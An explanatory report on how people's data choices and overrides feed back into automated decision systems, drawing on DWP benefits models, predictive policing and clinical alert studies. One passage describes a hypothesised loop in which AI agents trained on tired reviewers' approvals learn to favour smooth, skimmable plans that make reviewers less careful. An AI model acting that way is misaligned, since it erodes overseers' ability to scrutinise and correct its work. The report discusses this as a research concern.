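# How the people behind automated decisions see, or fail to see, the effects of their data choices

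## The people who make data choices and what they would need to know

An automated decision system is software that scores, ranks, recommends or decides cases about people, with or without a person confirming the result. Tax agencies use such systems to choose which returns to audit, police forces to plan patrols, health services to pick patients for extra care, and welfare departments to look for fraud. Many of these systems learn from records that people made of earlier cases. An official might have refused a recommendation, a contract worker might have sorted scanned letters into categories, or an analyst might have deleted a batch of files that looked wrong. While doing their immediate work, these people also changed, perhaps slightly, how the software would later treat somebody else.

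A data choice is anything a person does that changes what a later version of a system learns from, or what it looks up while handling a case. In *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* (2018), Veale, Van Kleek and Binns interviewed 27 people who worked on machine learning for public bodies in five countries, and observed that the people who collect data and the people who use the resulting models are often unaware of each other. It is hard to correct a habit, or take responsibility for it, when its results appear two years later in another office.

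### Operators, labellers and dataset builders

An operator accepts, rejects or changes a system's outputs as part of their job. Rejecting or changing an output is an override. Operators vary widely in how much discretion they have. At one regional police department, staff worked down a ranked list of vulnerable victims in order, on the advice of an ethics committee, though they could always use their professional judgement to override the ranking. A predictive policing project elsewhere showed officers several likely locations and let them choose by intuition. Tax auditors use a model's output to decide whom to investigate, and the fraud they uncover goes into the data for later models. One agency worried that this could give auditors an incentive to hold back a first case while more accumulated.

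In the EU's AI Act, an "operator" is a provider, deployer, importer, distributor or similar party, not the employee at the screen, according to a list of the Act's terms from the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator.

Labellers are paid to attach categories, ratings or corrections to data that somebody else uses to train or test a system. The client who commissions the work, called the requester, writes the instructions. Labellers spend the working day comparing one item after another with those instructions and choosing a category for each. According to the book chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, labelling examples replaced expert systems, in which programmers tried to write down the reasoning of specialists. That attempt failed partly because people cannot always explain how they reason. Developers turned to asking people to label examples and left an algorithm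 to work out how to predict the labels. Labellers no longer have to give reasons for their choices, so the data doesn't include those reasons.

A dataset builder, who may be one analyst or a whole team, decides what data to collect, keep, merge and discard. Much of this work feels like tidying. A police modeller told Veale and colleagues about a woman who rang whenever her child was out after 10pm and could usually report half an hour later that all was well. Her calls made it look, in the model for missing-person staffing, as if children always vanished at 10pm, so the modeller removed her by hand. A contractor who scored gang members for knife-crime risk began with 18,000 variables and cut them to 200, then 20, then 8, because people needed to see how the score worked.

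Choosing which column represents the outcome can matter more than any deletion. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of a healthcare algorithm whose developers used patients' costs as a stand-in for their needs. It found that Black patients cost less than other patients in equally poor health, so the algorithm underestimated how much they would gain from extra care. The chapter adds that the health system may simply have wanted to cut costs, in which case the problem was the goal rather than the choice of column.

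### How a record becomes a score

A model here is a rule that takes the recorded facts of a case and returns a number. An algorithm, rather than a person, sets the rule by adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs fit a collection of past cases as closely as possible. Those cases are the training data. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, defines training data as "data used for training an AI system through fitting its learnable parameters".

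Each past case usually carries a label, the answer that the model should learn to give, such as "fraud" or "no fraud", "urgent" or "routine". The label may come from a labeller, an operator's past decision, or an event that somebody recorded later, such as a missed loan payment. But the same chapter argues that many attempts to predict something objective actually copy human judgement, because a person had to decide what counted as an instance. A column headed "fraud" may hold what officials concluded about claimants, which can differ from what the claimants did.

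The threshold determines which of the model's scores lead to action. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.7. Staff check every case that scores 0.7 or more and leave the rest alone. Managers can lower the threshold to 0.6 and send many more people for checks without changing the model.

Retraining means fitting a new version of the model to data that include records made since the last version. It is the main way a choice about one person's case affects another person's. Some automated systems aren't retrained, such as software in which programmers have encoded written eligibility rules. An officer can override a hundred results in such a system, and the rules will stay the same until somebody rewrites them.

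### A benefits office

In an invented but plausible example, claimants send a benefits office their payslips, tenancy agreements and bank statements. Labellers at an outside firm have sorted thousands of such documents by type and marked some as unclear or inconsistent. The office uses their categories to turn each new scan into data for a model, which scores each claim for possible fraud and flags those at 0.7 or above. An officer reviews each flagged claim. If she accepts the flag, investigators take up the claim; otherwise, the office closes it without an investigation. Once a year, a small data team combines the labellers' categories with the officers' decisions and the investigators' findings, drops files it considers unusable, and retrains the model.

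The following spring a man sends in a creased, half-legible tenancy agreement. The new model scores his claim at 0.74, where the old one would have scored it at 0.66. The labellers may have marked creased pages as inconsistent because their instructions offered no better category. Officers may have accepted flags on such claims more often than on others, or the data team may have dropped the files in which a claimant later sent a clean copy. His claim now goes to an officer, and the people whose choices raised his score don't know about him.

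Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a similar system for a narrower task, checking requests for advances from new claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, who are waiting for their first payment. The department provided 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. Since around 2022, according to Counsel magazine, a model has given each applicant a risk score, and staff review those who score above a threshold. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of December 2025, states that the model's target comes from the outcomes of past advances and that an employee approves or declines every high-risk request. The employee does not see the risk rating or learn that a model made the referral. The department mixes control cases in with the high-risk ones to guard against bias. It withheld its description of the training data and how it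 cleaned them under the Freedom of Information Act.

It names no outside company, so it has no counterpart to the labellers in the invented office. Commercial AI services do have counterparts, and *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) includes data gathering and labelling in the supply chain.

The department also uses employees' decisions to judge the model's accuracy. In DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the same model, the department counts a referral as correct if a member of staff then refuses the payment. The model referred people aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, yet staff refused the older group's referred requests at only 0.58 times the rate of the younger group's. It referred non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate of UK nationals, but staff refused the two groups'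 referred requests about equally often. Because of these mismatches, the department decided to retrain the model. An employee who approved a referred request from a sixty-year-old therefore added slightly to the evidence for changing the model, but could not have learned this from the referral.

The same arrangement may spread. The department is testing a second model that helps select Universal Credit claims for wider reviews, and staff again make the decisions (IBTimes UK, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*).

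### Three questions of visibility

Visibility is whether a person can find out what becomes of their choice. It comes down to three questions:

- Is my choice kept and reused?
- For which system and purpose?
- What difference did it make?

A person has visibility if they can find out the answers, even if they never look them up. An officer who guesses right but has no way to check does not have visibility.

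It is easy to confuse storing a decision with reusing it. Any benefits office stores its decisions, if only for appeals. An officer who knows that her rejection is in the case file may not know that the data team copies it into a training set. An explanation of the data's purpose also has to name the system to be useful. A labeller who is told, truthfully, that her work "helps computers read documents" still cannot tell whether the documents will be used to speed up payments or to pick out suspects. She might treat a creased page differently if she knew.

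What difference a choice made is much harder to establish, because the question concerns a world in which the choice went the other way. In principle one trains the model twice, with the officer's decision included and with it left out, and compares the two scores for a later claim *x*:

effect on *x* = score with the decision − score without it

One decision among hundreds of thousands will usually have almost no effect on a model, but it can have a large effect when there are few records. A police modeller told Veale and colleagues about a force that had barely any reports of human trafficking. After a tip-off, someone in intelligence looked into car washes. That enquiry supplied nearly all the data for the force's trafficking model, which then predicted trafficking only at car washes.

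The effect of a single decision can be too small to see, but the effects of a habit add up. The age pattern in the DWP figures appears only across a year of decisions by many employees. A truthful answer to an officer who asks what her decisions changed will therefore often be about a group, for example that her team's rejections of a certain kind of flag lowered later scores for a certain kind of claim.

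Organisations sometimes keep information from staff deliberately, and for defensible reasons. The DWP conceals the origin of a referral so that staff judge the request and not the score. One tax agency told its auditors what a model was designed to detect but withheld the individual risk indicators, in case auditors based their investigations on them. But an organisation can hide where a referral came from and still tell staff how their decisions are used. The DWP could tell its staff that it uses their approvals and refusals to evaluate a model, without revealing which referrals the model had produced.

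### Explaining an output is a different task

An explanation traces one result back to its inputs. For example, it might attribute a claim's score of 0.74 to the tenancy agreement and a recent change of address. To see the effects of their own data choices, people instead need to trace each choice forward to the results for other people.

One tax agency in Veale and colleagues' interviews had to build a tool for the backward task. A new model was flagging deductions that the agency had often wrongly allowed in earlier years, so taxpayers rang to complain, and call-centre staff needed an explanation for each caller. Such a tool may serve callers well, but it would not tell an auditor whether her own past decisions affected what the model flags. Likewise, a labeller could learn exactly how far her work had shifted the scores and still be unable to explain a single score. Cobbe and colleagues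 report a growing recognition among researchers that explaining a model does not explain the whole system, because the organisational processes around the model also shape the outputs.

### Two senses of accountability

Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes accountability as a virtue, which people praise, from accountability as an arrangement. The virtue is a quality of officials or organisations, close to responsiveness and a willingness to act openly and fairly. People disagree about what it requires. In a debate that began in the 1930s, Finer held that a civil servant's highest virtue was obedience to the government of the day, while Friedrich wanted responsiveness to what the public commonly needed. Politicians also use the word for its appeal. Between 2001 and 2006, it appeared in the titles of 50 to 70 bills in each two-year term of the US Congress, though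 most of those bills hardly used it elsewhere.

Accountability as a mechanism is a relation between an actor and what Bovens calls a forum, such as a manager, a court, an audit office or a parliament. The actor must report its conduct to the forum and justify it. The forum can ask questions and then pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen secure redress without the power to impose formal penalties. The actor need not face consequences in every case, but they must be possible, or the actor is only volunteering information.

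For data choices, the more useful sense of accountability is the mechanism, because one can check whether a body exists that can ask questions and whether consequences can follow. Cobbe and colleagues also use this sense. They warn that the other sense leads engineers to treat accountability as a technical feature of "Accountable AI", when it belongs to the organisations responsible for the software.

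An exchange from October 2026 in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) shows how much depends on the informing stage. Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked the DWP how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, what proportion were upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The department replied that it does not use such models to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, and gave none of the figures. The reply is consistent with the department's use of the advances model, which sends requests to a member of staff rather than straight to investigators. Yet the department had already published referral and refusal ratios by age for that model, and Spencer's question did not elicit them.

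In the invented office, the officer answers to her manager for each claim, and the office answers to a tribunal. She cannot explain an effect she has no way to discover, and the tribunal will not ask about labellers it has never heard of. Even with full information, it may not be clear whose conduct the tribunal should judge, because so many people have shaped the score. Showing people the effects of their choices would not by itself create accountability, since an office could send every officer and labeller a monthly account of what their choices had done and still answer to nobody for the results.

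## How accepting or rejecting an output changes the data for later decisions

In the invented benefits office, one officer's rejection might reach another claimant like this:

1. The model scores a claim at 0.74. The officer's screen shows a flag, the claimant's documents and two buttons, "accept" and "reject".
2. The officer recognises the landlord on the tenancy agreement, knows that his paperwork is always a mess, and rejects the flag.
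3. The case system logs the claim number, the model version, the score, the word "rejected" and the time. The log has no field for landlords.
4. Months later, the data team turns the log into labels. Its rule gives "fraud" to every claim in which investigators found fraud, and "not fraud" to all the others.
5. The team retrains the model on the old labels and the new ones together.
6. A stranger's claim comes in with a similar tenancy agreement, and the new model scores it slightly lower than the old one would have.

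The log at step 3 doesn't include the officer's reason. At step 4, her decision that the claim wasn't worth investigating becomes a label of "no fraud", although nobody checked whether the claimant had committed fraud.

Her click adds a label to the data, which may be a poor record of what she thought. It also determines whether investigators open the file, and so whether the office ever finds out what the claimant did. Better record-keeping can improve the label, but the office still won't learn what claimants did if nobody opens their files.

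### What "accept" and "reject" leave out

An officer may accept a flag because she agrees with it, because she assumes the model has picked up something she missed, or because she is short of time. The log stores the same value in each case. Rejections are just as ambiguous, though people who design these systems sometimes treat them as corrections. *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events*, an article about software that looks for harmful reactions to medicines, recommends "accept/override" dashboards as a way to turn false alerts into training data, which works if the alerts that clinicians override really are false.

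Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, also want to train clinical systems on overrides, but they start from the ambiguity of what an override means. They cite a review of studies in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts. Hospitals usually take such figures to mean that the alerts are bad or the staff are tired. Singh and colleagues argue that each override is also a comparison, because the clinician saw the system's recommendation and preferred something else. Chatbot developers pay people to compare pairs of answers in this way.

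In Singh and colleagues' main example, the system recommends that a 67-year-old with heart failure start an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that lowers the risk of going into hospital. An experienced doctor checks the patient's kidney function and potassium and accepts. A nurse practitioner two years out of training knows that the guidelines favour the drug, but he has never started a patient on it by himself, so he overrides the recommendation and refers the patient to a cardiologist. A third clinician accepts, as she does with 95% of recommendations. Singh and colleagues treat only the experienced doctor's response as reliable evidence about the drug, though a simple count would record two responses in favour and one against.

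They sort overrides by cause, and each cause calls for a different change:

| Why the clinician overrode | Example | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Knew something missing from the record | The patient admitted skipping a medicine | The information the system holds |
| Disagreed on the same information | The patient's potassium was too high | The recommendation |
| Agreed, but could not act then | No time to counsel the patient on this visit | Nothing |
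| Had to follow a local protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The system's record of local rules |
| Lacked the skill or confidence | Had never started the drug | The estimate of the clinician's capability |

Clinicians don't tick these categories, so the system would have to infer them. The proposal gives each clinician a capability score, κ, between 0 and 1 for each area of medicine, and weights their responses accordingly:

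weight = β₀ + β₁κ

One model estimates how good each recommendation is. Another estimates each clinician's capability from how well the first model predicts what that clinician does, and the two models update in turn. The aim is to prevent what Singh and colleagues call suppression bias. If 35 of 50 family doctors override the heart drug because they are unsure how to start it, an unweighted system will rate the drug a poor recommendation and stop suggesting it. Weighting the responses can reverse that rating, but only if each of the 15 acceptances counts for more than 35/15, or about 2.3, times as much as each override.

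The scheme is also circular, because it rates clinicians as capable when they agree with a model trained on clinicians' choices. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this and propose an outside check, in which developers discard a model if the actions it prefers are associated with worse results for patients. But a patient who ends up in hospital after a referral might have ended up there anyway, so the check depends on working out whether the action caused the result. If the experts share a bad habit, giving their responses extra weight would also spread it faster. The proposal grew out of work on a live system, but Singh and colleagues have not yet reported tests of its predictions.

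Accepting an output can also distort the data used for later training. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and ask a person to approve some of them. An alert reviewer may study a plan and refuse it, while a tired one may approve it because the explanation reads smoothly. If the developer counts the tired reviewer's approvals as successes and trains the agent on them, the agent can begin to favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which make the next reviewer less careful. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever developers measure approval but want approval after proper scrutiny. The paper presents this as a possible loop, supported by research on fatigue and on users' liking for flattering chatbots, but does not measure an agent that changed in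 this way.

The benefits office has some protection against careless acceptances, because an investigator then looks at the claim and may find nothing wrong. Careless rejections don't get this check, because rejecting an output closes the file.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

The general form of this problem is called selective labels, where people learn the true outcome only for cases that earlier decisions caused somebody to examine. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of predicting heart attacks and related emergencies from heart tracings, credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem for machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers had long studied a similar problem called verification bias. A hospital knows for certain who has a disease only among the patients it sends for the definitive test, and doctors choose those patients partly because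 they look ill. Courts face the same problem with bail, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains. When a defendant stays in jail until trial, nobody can observe what he would have done if released.

The benefits office wants to know the probability of fraud given a claim's recorded facts, P(fraud | features), but its investigators can only tell it that probability among claims whose flags an officer accepted, P(fraud | features, accepted).

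Suppose the model flags 1,000 claims, half from people with cash incomes and half from people on salaries. Of these, 30% of the cash-income claims and 10% of the salaried claims are fraudulent. Officers accept 80% of the flags on cash-income claims and 20% of those on salaried claims, choosing at random within each type. Investigators find every fraud in the files they receive.

| | Cash income | Salaried |
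|---|---|---|
| Flagged claims | 500 | 500 |
| Fraudulent claims | 150 (30%) | 50 (10%) |
| Accepted and investigated | 400 | 100 |
| Frauds found | 120 | 10 |
| Frauds missed | 30 | 40 |
| Recorded fraud rate if rejected claims count as "not fraud" | 24% | 2% |
| Recorded fraud rate if the team drops rejected claims | 30% | 10% |

When rejected claims count as "not fraud", the recorded fraud rate is the true rate multiplied by the acceptance rate, which gives 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for cash incomes and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for salaries. The true rates differ by 3 to 1, but the officers accepted cash-income claims at four times the rate of salaried ones, so the recorded rates differ by 12 to 1. The office missed more fraud among salaried claimants than among those with cash incomes, yet a model trained on these records would direct even less of its attention to salaried claimants.

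Dropping the rejected claims restores the true rates here only because the officers chose at random within each type. Real officers try to choose well. Suppose they telephone salaried claimants before deciding, and claimants' hesitations help them pick 100 claims, of which 40 are fraudulent. Nothing from the calls is recorded in the file. If the data team now drops the rejected claims, it records a fraud rate of 40% for salaried claims, above the 30% for cash incomes, and the new model will treat salaried claims as riskier even though fewer of them are fraudulent. If the team instead counted the rejected claims as "not fraud", it would record 40 frauds in 500 claims, or 8%, which is close to the true 10%. The better officers choose using unrecorded information, the more misleading it is to drop the claims they rejected.

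*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) names two assumptions that together allow an exact answer. The first is "missing at random" given the recorded facts, which means that among claims that look identical on file, the officer's choice is unrelated to fraud. The telephone calls violate this assumption. The second is overlap, which means that every kind of claim has some chance of being investigated. If officers reject every flag on a salaried claim, dropping the claims whose flags were rejected leaves no salaried claims to learn from.

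Without the first assumption, the team can state only a range for each group's fraud rate. In the table, investigators found 10 frauds among 100 salaried claims and didn't check the other 400. If none of those 400 were fraudulent, the true rate is 2%, and if all of them were, it is 82%. The same calculation for cash incomes gives 24% to 44%. Because the ranges overlap, the team can't tell from the records alone which group commits more fraud. Investigating some rejected claims at random would narrow both ranges.

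The model's threshold also hides outcomes, because nobody reviews a claim that scores below 0.7. Nasraoui and Shafto (2016), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction Biases in the Big Data Cycle*, analysed systems that show people only the items they are predicted to find relevant. People's responses can reveal that a selected item was irrelevant, but not that an unselected item was relevant. Nasraoui and Shafto call the unseen items a blind spot. Singh and colleagues expect a similar problem in hospitals. Once the system stops making a recommendation, clinicians can't accept or override it, and the low override rate makes the system appear to work well.

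Someone reading the records might also mistake a change in staff for a change in the public. According to *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), hidden labels can create an apparent shift in how a case's features relate to its outcome. If a new manager told the officers to accept a random half of the salaried flags, the recorded fraud rate for salaried claims would rise from 2% to 5% with no increase in actual fraud.

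Missing outcomes also limit checks for unfairness. An auditor can compare groups' acceptance rates from the log alone, since this doesn't require true outcomes. But she can't work out what share of each group's fraud the officers missed without knowing what was in the rejected files. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when a fairness measure depends on outcomes, calculating it from accepted cases alone gives developers a flawed target. They can use a second model to predict the missing outcomes, but the fairness figure is then only as good as those predictions. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) tries human judgement instead. It studies predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery anyone observes. It scores a model in the usual way where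 the outcome is certain and against experts' guesses where it isn't.

### How repetition makes a small difference large

The fraud example covers only one round of decisions. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) works out what can happen after many rounds, using a deliberately simple model of a police force with one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B. Each day the officer draws a ball, patrols the matching area and puts the ball back. If she discovers a crime, she adds another ball of the same colour. The mix of colours is the force's estimate of where crime happens, and it also sets the chance that she patrols each area the next day.

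Suppose first that both areas have the same crime rate. The force never learns this, because the long-run share of patrols that A receives is a random draw from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the balls initially in the urn. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split between the two areas is equally likely.

Suppose the officer now discovers crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Ensign and colleagues set the goal of patrolling in proportion to crime, which would send 10/21 of patrols, or 47.6%, to A. In the long run, the urn model instead sends every patrol to B, because more visits there lead to more discoveries, which lead to more visits.

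Residents also report crimes, and they do so wherever the officer happens to be. Ensign and colleagues derived a formula for the long-run split when the force counts both kinds of incident. With the crime rates above, and residents reporting in proportion to true crime, the formula gives:

| Weight on discovered crimes | Weight on reported crimes | Long-run share of patrols in A |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 47.6% |
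| 50% | 50% | 46.4% |
| 90% | 10% | 37.6% |
| 99% | 1% | 9.0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Reports reduce the distortion but don't eliminate it. Residents of some areas may report less than others, in which case even the top row would be wrong.

Ensign and colleagues also proved that a police force can stop the runaway loop by adjusting the data it feeds into the system, without altering the software. The adjustment corrects for how often officers patrol each area. For example, the force could weight each discovery by one divided by the probability that officers were sent to that area that day. If A gets 90% of patrols and B gets 10%, a discovery in B then counts nine times as much as one in A. On average, each area contributes to the data in proportion to its crime rate, however patrols are divided. A benefits office could weight its investigated claims in the same way if it knew how likely officers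 were to accept each kind of flag and that likelihood was never zero.

### Performative prediction

In the urn model, patrols change what the police record but don't affect crime itself. Predictions can also change the outcome they predict. A navigation service that predicts a clear road sends drivers there and may cause a jam. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the general theory, in which the distribution of data depends on the model in use.

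The usual response is to retrain on the new data, put the new model into use and repeat. If this process converges, it produces a performatively stable model, which fits the data it generates better than any other model would, so further retraining leaves it unchanged. A stable model may not be the best one, because a different model might produce different data and predict those more accurately. The 2020 paper proved that retraining converges when the data respond only weakly to changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain conditions on its shape. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

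Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asked what happens when the model's influence is strong. He supposes that the average recorded outcome has two parts:

recorded outcome = stable part + β × current score

The stable part would be there whatever the model predicted, and β measures how strongly today's score affects tomorrow's record. If the stable parts are 0.3 for cash-income claims and 0.1 for salaried ones, and β is 0.5 for both, repeated retraining takes the scores to 0.6 and 0.2, which are too high but still in the true ratio of 3 to 1. If β is 1.5, the scores grow without limit. Developers can prevent this by adding a penalty, δ, for large scores, which divides every update by 1 + δ. With a penalty of 1, the scores settle at 0.6 and 0.2 again. So retraining can recover the stable pattern even when the model's own influence is much larger than the stable part.

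The ratio survives because β is the same for both groups. Hardt's more general formula allows it to vary:

final score = stable part / (1 + δ − β)

If officers defer to the model on cash-income claims (β = 0.5) and ignore it on salaried ones (β = 0), retraining without a penalty converges to scores of 0.6 and 0.1, doubling the difference between the groups. The officers in the earlier example, who accepted flags on one type of claim four times as often as on the other, may well give the model similarly uneven influence.

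Hardt's result also helps explain the urn model. Reported crimes act like a stable part of the data because they enter the record no matter where the officer goes. When the force counts only crimes that officers discover, an area without patrols adds no data that could correct the estimate.

All this assumes that somebody eventually sees the outcome for every kind of case. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, removed that assumption and found that retraining can go as wrong as the model's settings allow, even if predictions have no effect on behaviour. In lending terms, nine in ten applicants in their example belong to one group and one in ten to another, and all of them would repay. The model has one adjustable number. At zero it treats the groups alike, and higher values favour the minority at the majority's expense. If the lender could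 see every outcome, the best setting would be zero. But at any setting above zero, the lender accepts only the minority, sees every loan repaid, and raises the number to its maximum when retraining the model.

The example is a worst case, built to show how large the error can get. Valdrighi and colleagues also offer a remedy that uses what the lender knows about rejected applicants. The lender sets a range for each one's probability of repaying, say 40% to 90%, and trains the model to do well even if the true probabilities lie at the least favourable ends of those ranges. The resulting model stays within a calculable distance of the one that complete information would have produced, and the distance shrinks as the lender accepts more people or narrows the ranges. In their lending experiments, the method performed almost as well as training on every applicant's outcome. The ranges must contain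 the true probabilities, which a range of 0% to 100% always does, but a range that wide adds very little information.

### When treatment prevents the outcome

In the benefits office, accepting a flag reveals whether fraud took place, but on a hospital ward, accepting an alert may prevent the event that the model predicted. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. A model warns that a patient is at high risk, doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure holds. The record now shows a patient who had every warning sign but did not go into shock. After enough such cases, the model appears to overestimate the risk, and retraining will lower its scores for patients like those its warnings helped.

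Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. In another of Balcarcel and colleagues' illustrations, a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for certain stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients whose predicted chance is at least 10%. These patients go without it and die, and the retrained model predicts a zero chance of survival for similar patients. Acting on a prediction can push later scores up or down, depending on whether the action prevents the predicted outcome or helps cause it.

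In 2023, Vaid and colleagues tried to estimate the size of such effects by simulating the use of prediction models on 130,000 intensive-care admissions at hospitals in New York and Boston. They varied how often clinicians followed the models and how well the treatment worked. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reported that after one retraining, a model for predicting deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of surviving patients it correctly leaves unflagged. The researchers held the share of deaths that the model caught at 90%, so the loss meant more false alarms. They recommended that developers simulate a model's retraining plan for each hospital that will use it. They also called for records of how and when predictions influence care, since most proposed remedies need that information.

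A later study by Colacci, Adam and colleagues, *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, comes closer to real use. It examined CHARTwatch, which St Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used since October 2020 to predict when patients on medical wards will deteriorate. The researchers used surveys and patients' charts to follow 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians described 36 of the alerts as expected, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34, and their agreement was associated with what they did next. The researchers then used these observations to set up simulations of retraining. In the simulated conditions closest to the real ward, about one alert in ten saved a patient. Performance, on a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, changed by less than 2% at any one retraining, but the changes added up over time.

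That is much milder than the worst of the simulated intensive-care results, although the two studies used different models, wards and measures. The Toronto researchers observed real responses to real alerts but only simulated the retraining. The evidence so far does not include a hospital that retrained a model in use and measured the damage.

Colacci and colleagues also tested, as a repair, removing every patient who had an alert and then did not deteriorate, since the alert might have saved them. They concluded that this may help. But some of those patients were never in danger. Once they are removed, every remaining patient with an alert is one who deteriorated, so the data contain no record of false alarms.

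Leaving some patients untreated would show whether the predictions were right, but *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) points out that ethical, clinical and regulatory limits restrict this. A less harmful option is to keep the older records. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes research on feedback loops, which found that retraining on the full history held up better than updating on recent data alone. This is plausible because the history includes patients treated before the model could influence their care, though the advantage should fade as those records age.

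### Systems that do not retrain

Many systems do not learn from whether people accept or reject their outputs. Some apply written rules, and others use a model that its developers trained once and then locked. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that the term "human in the loop" is misleading for most deployed decision systems, because these systems apply previously trained models and the decisions do not feed back into them. The researchers think systems that learn interactively from people's feedback are far from being used in consequential settings.

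When an officer accepts or rejects an output, the system usually doesn't change immediately, but the decision can affect it later. The DWP, for instance, counted its staff's refusals when it assessed the advances model, and then decided to retrain it. Teaching a system is still different from overseeing it, since an officer whose rejections improve next year's model may have no power over this year's.

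Accepting or rejecting an output can affect later decisions even if the model itself doesn't change, because it can change the data the model receives. According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a model that uses clinicians' actions as inputs, such as checks of vital signs, may create feedback loops. If an alert prompts a nurse to check a patient every hour, and the model treats frequent checks as a sign of danger, the next score will rise even if the patient is no worse. The same could happen with a benefits model that uses past investigations as an input. If an officer accepts a flag and the claimant is investigated, the claimant's next application may get a higher risk score even though the investigators found nothing.

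Responses to a locked model's outputs can also change the data used to build a new model. In another part of the intensive-care simulation, hospitals first used a model that predicts kidney injury and then built one that predicts deaths. Treatment prompted by the kidney model altered the records, which lowered the death model's specificity by 8% to 15%. Clinicians responding to kidney alerts would have no reason to think they were affecting a model that hadn't been built yet.

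Developers can also leave a model unchanged and put a second model in front of it. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) describes a hospital system built on a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. Before the system answers a question, a smaller model that retrains on users' feedback predicts whether the clinician will reject the answer. At one threshold, users rejected the answers to 88% of the questions it flagged, which is accurate enough for the system to decline such questions. At another, it caught 99% of the rejected answers, which suits extra safety checks. Few clinicians leave feedback, and Nasraoui and Shafto note that angry or disappointed users may have more reason to respond than others. Feedback from a vocal minority could then determine which questions the system answers for everyone else.

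Software that looks up past cases needs no training step. If the benefits office gave its officers a tool that showed colleagues' decisions on similar claims, a rejection could appear beside another person's claim within an hour.

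## What operators are shown about the later use of their decisions

When an officer in the benefits office rejects a flag, the claim closes and the next one appears. Whether she knows her rejection will go into next year's training data depends on what her employer tells her. Veale and colleagues' interviews give some idea of what public bodies told staff in her position. A dispute over a British immigration tool shows that outsiders can struggle to learn even what staff see on their screens.

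### What model builders told their colleagues

Veale and colleagues held their interviews in late 2016, 17 in person and 10 by telephone, in five OECD countries, not including the United States. Most of the interviewees were public servants or contractors who built models or managed projects. The study is therefore good evidence of what builders knew and chose to pass on, but it can't show what an auditor or patrol officer had worked out alone, or how common any practice was. No reliable register of projects existed, so the researchers found people through news databases, freedom of information requests and recommendations from other interviewees. They took notes instead of recording, because public bodies often forbid recording and it can make people less frank.

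The builders worked to explain their models, often to managers and clients. The head of analytics at one tax agency found that internal customers accepted a system more readily if they knew its logic. Staff at several agencies could build more complex models but often chose simpler ones for this reason. These explanations covered how a model turns a case into a score, but the study reports no similar effort to tell staff how their own records fed the model.

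### Police officers as a source of data

The police force whose trafficking model predicted only car washes had hardly investigated them before the tip-off. Its modeller knew this, and so understood that the predictions reflected where police had looked. The modeller also found the feedback loop hard to explain to senior staff.

Whoever followed up the tip-off presumably knew that the enquiry was on file, since police keep records of their investigations. It is unclear from the interviews whether that person knew a model would learn from it. The modeller had an unusually clear answer to the third question of visibility, what difference the choice made, but the person who could have used it worked in intelligence. An investigator who knew about the model might have marked the cases as the result of a tip-off, or warned the modeller that nobody had looked as hard anywhere else.

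A police project in a large city deliberately used officers' work as data. Its strongest predictions were accurate, but sending patrols to the predicted locations displaced crime. In the first four weeks of the trial, the chance of a correct prediction fell sharply. It was unclear whether criminals were reacting or the patrols had dealt with the easiest cases. The team decided to update the model every two or three weeks and added data on which officers went out and what they did. The project's lead said the predictions started to improve at the third update.

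Once officers' movements became training data for the model, an officer who logged a street as patrolled after skipping it would add a false record to the data used for later decisions, as well as mislead her sergeant. Veale and colleagues do not report whether anyone told the officers that their movements were being used this way.

In a national policing project, local intelligence officers who used to draw patrol maps checked the software's maps instead. An officer might know, for example, that the council had just changed the locks in a building with a high predicted risk of burglary. The intelligence officers presented what they knew at a weekly meeting of patrol officers and managers, and could see their corrections change the patrol plan. The project's lead did not say whether the corrections also went back into the data. If they didn't, the software could have kept rating the building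 as high risk until the burglary figures fell.

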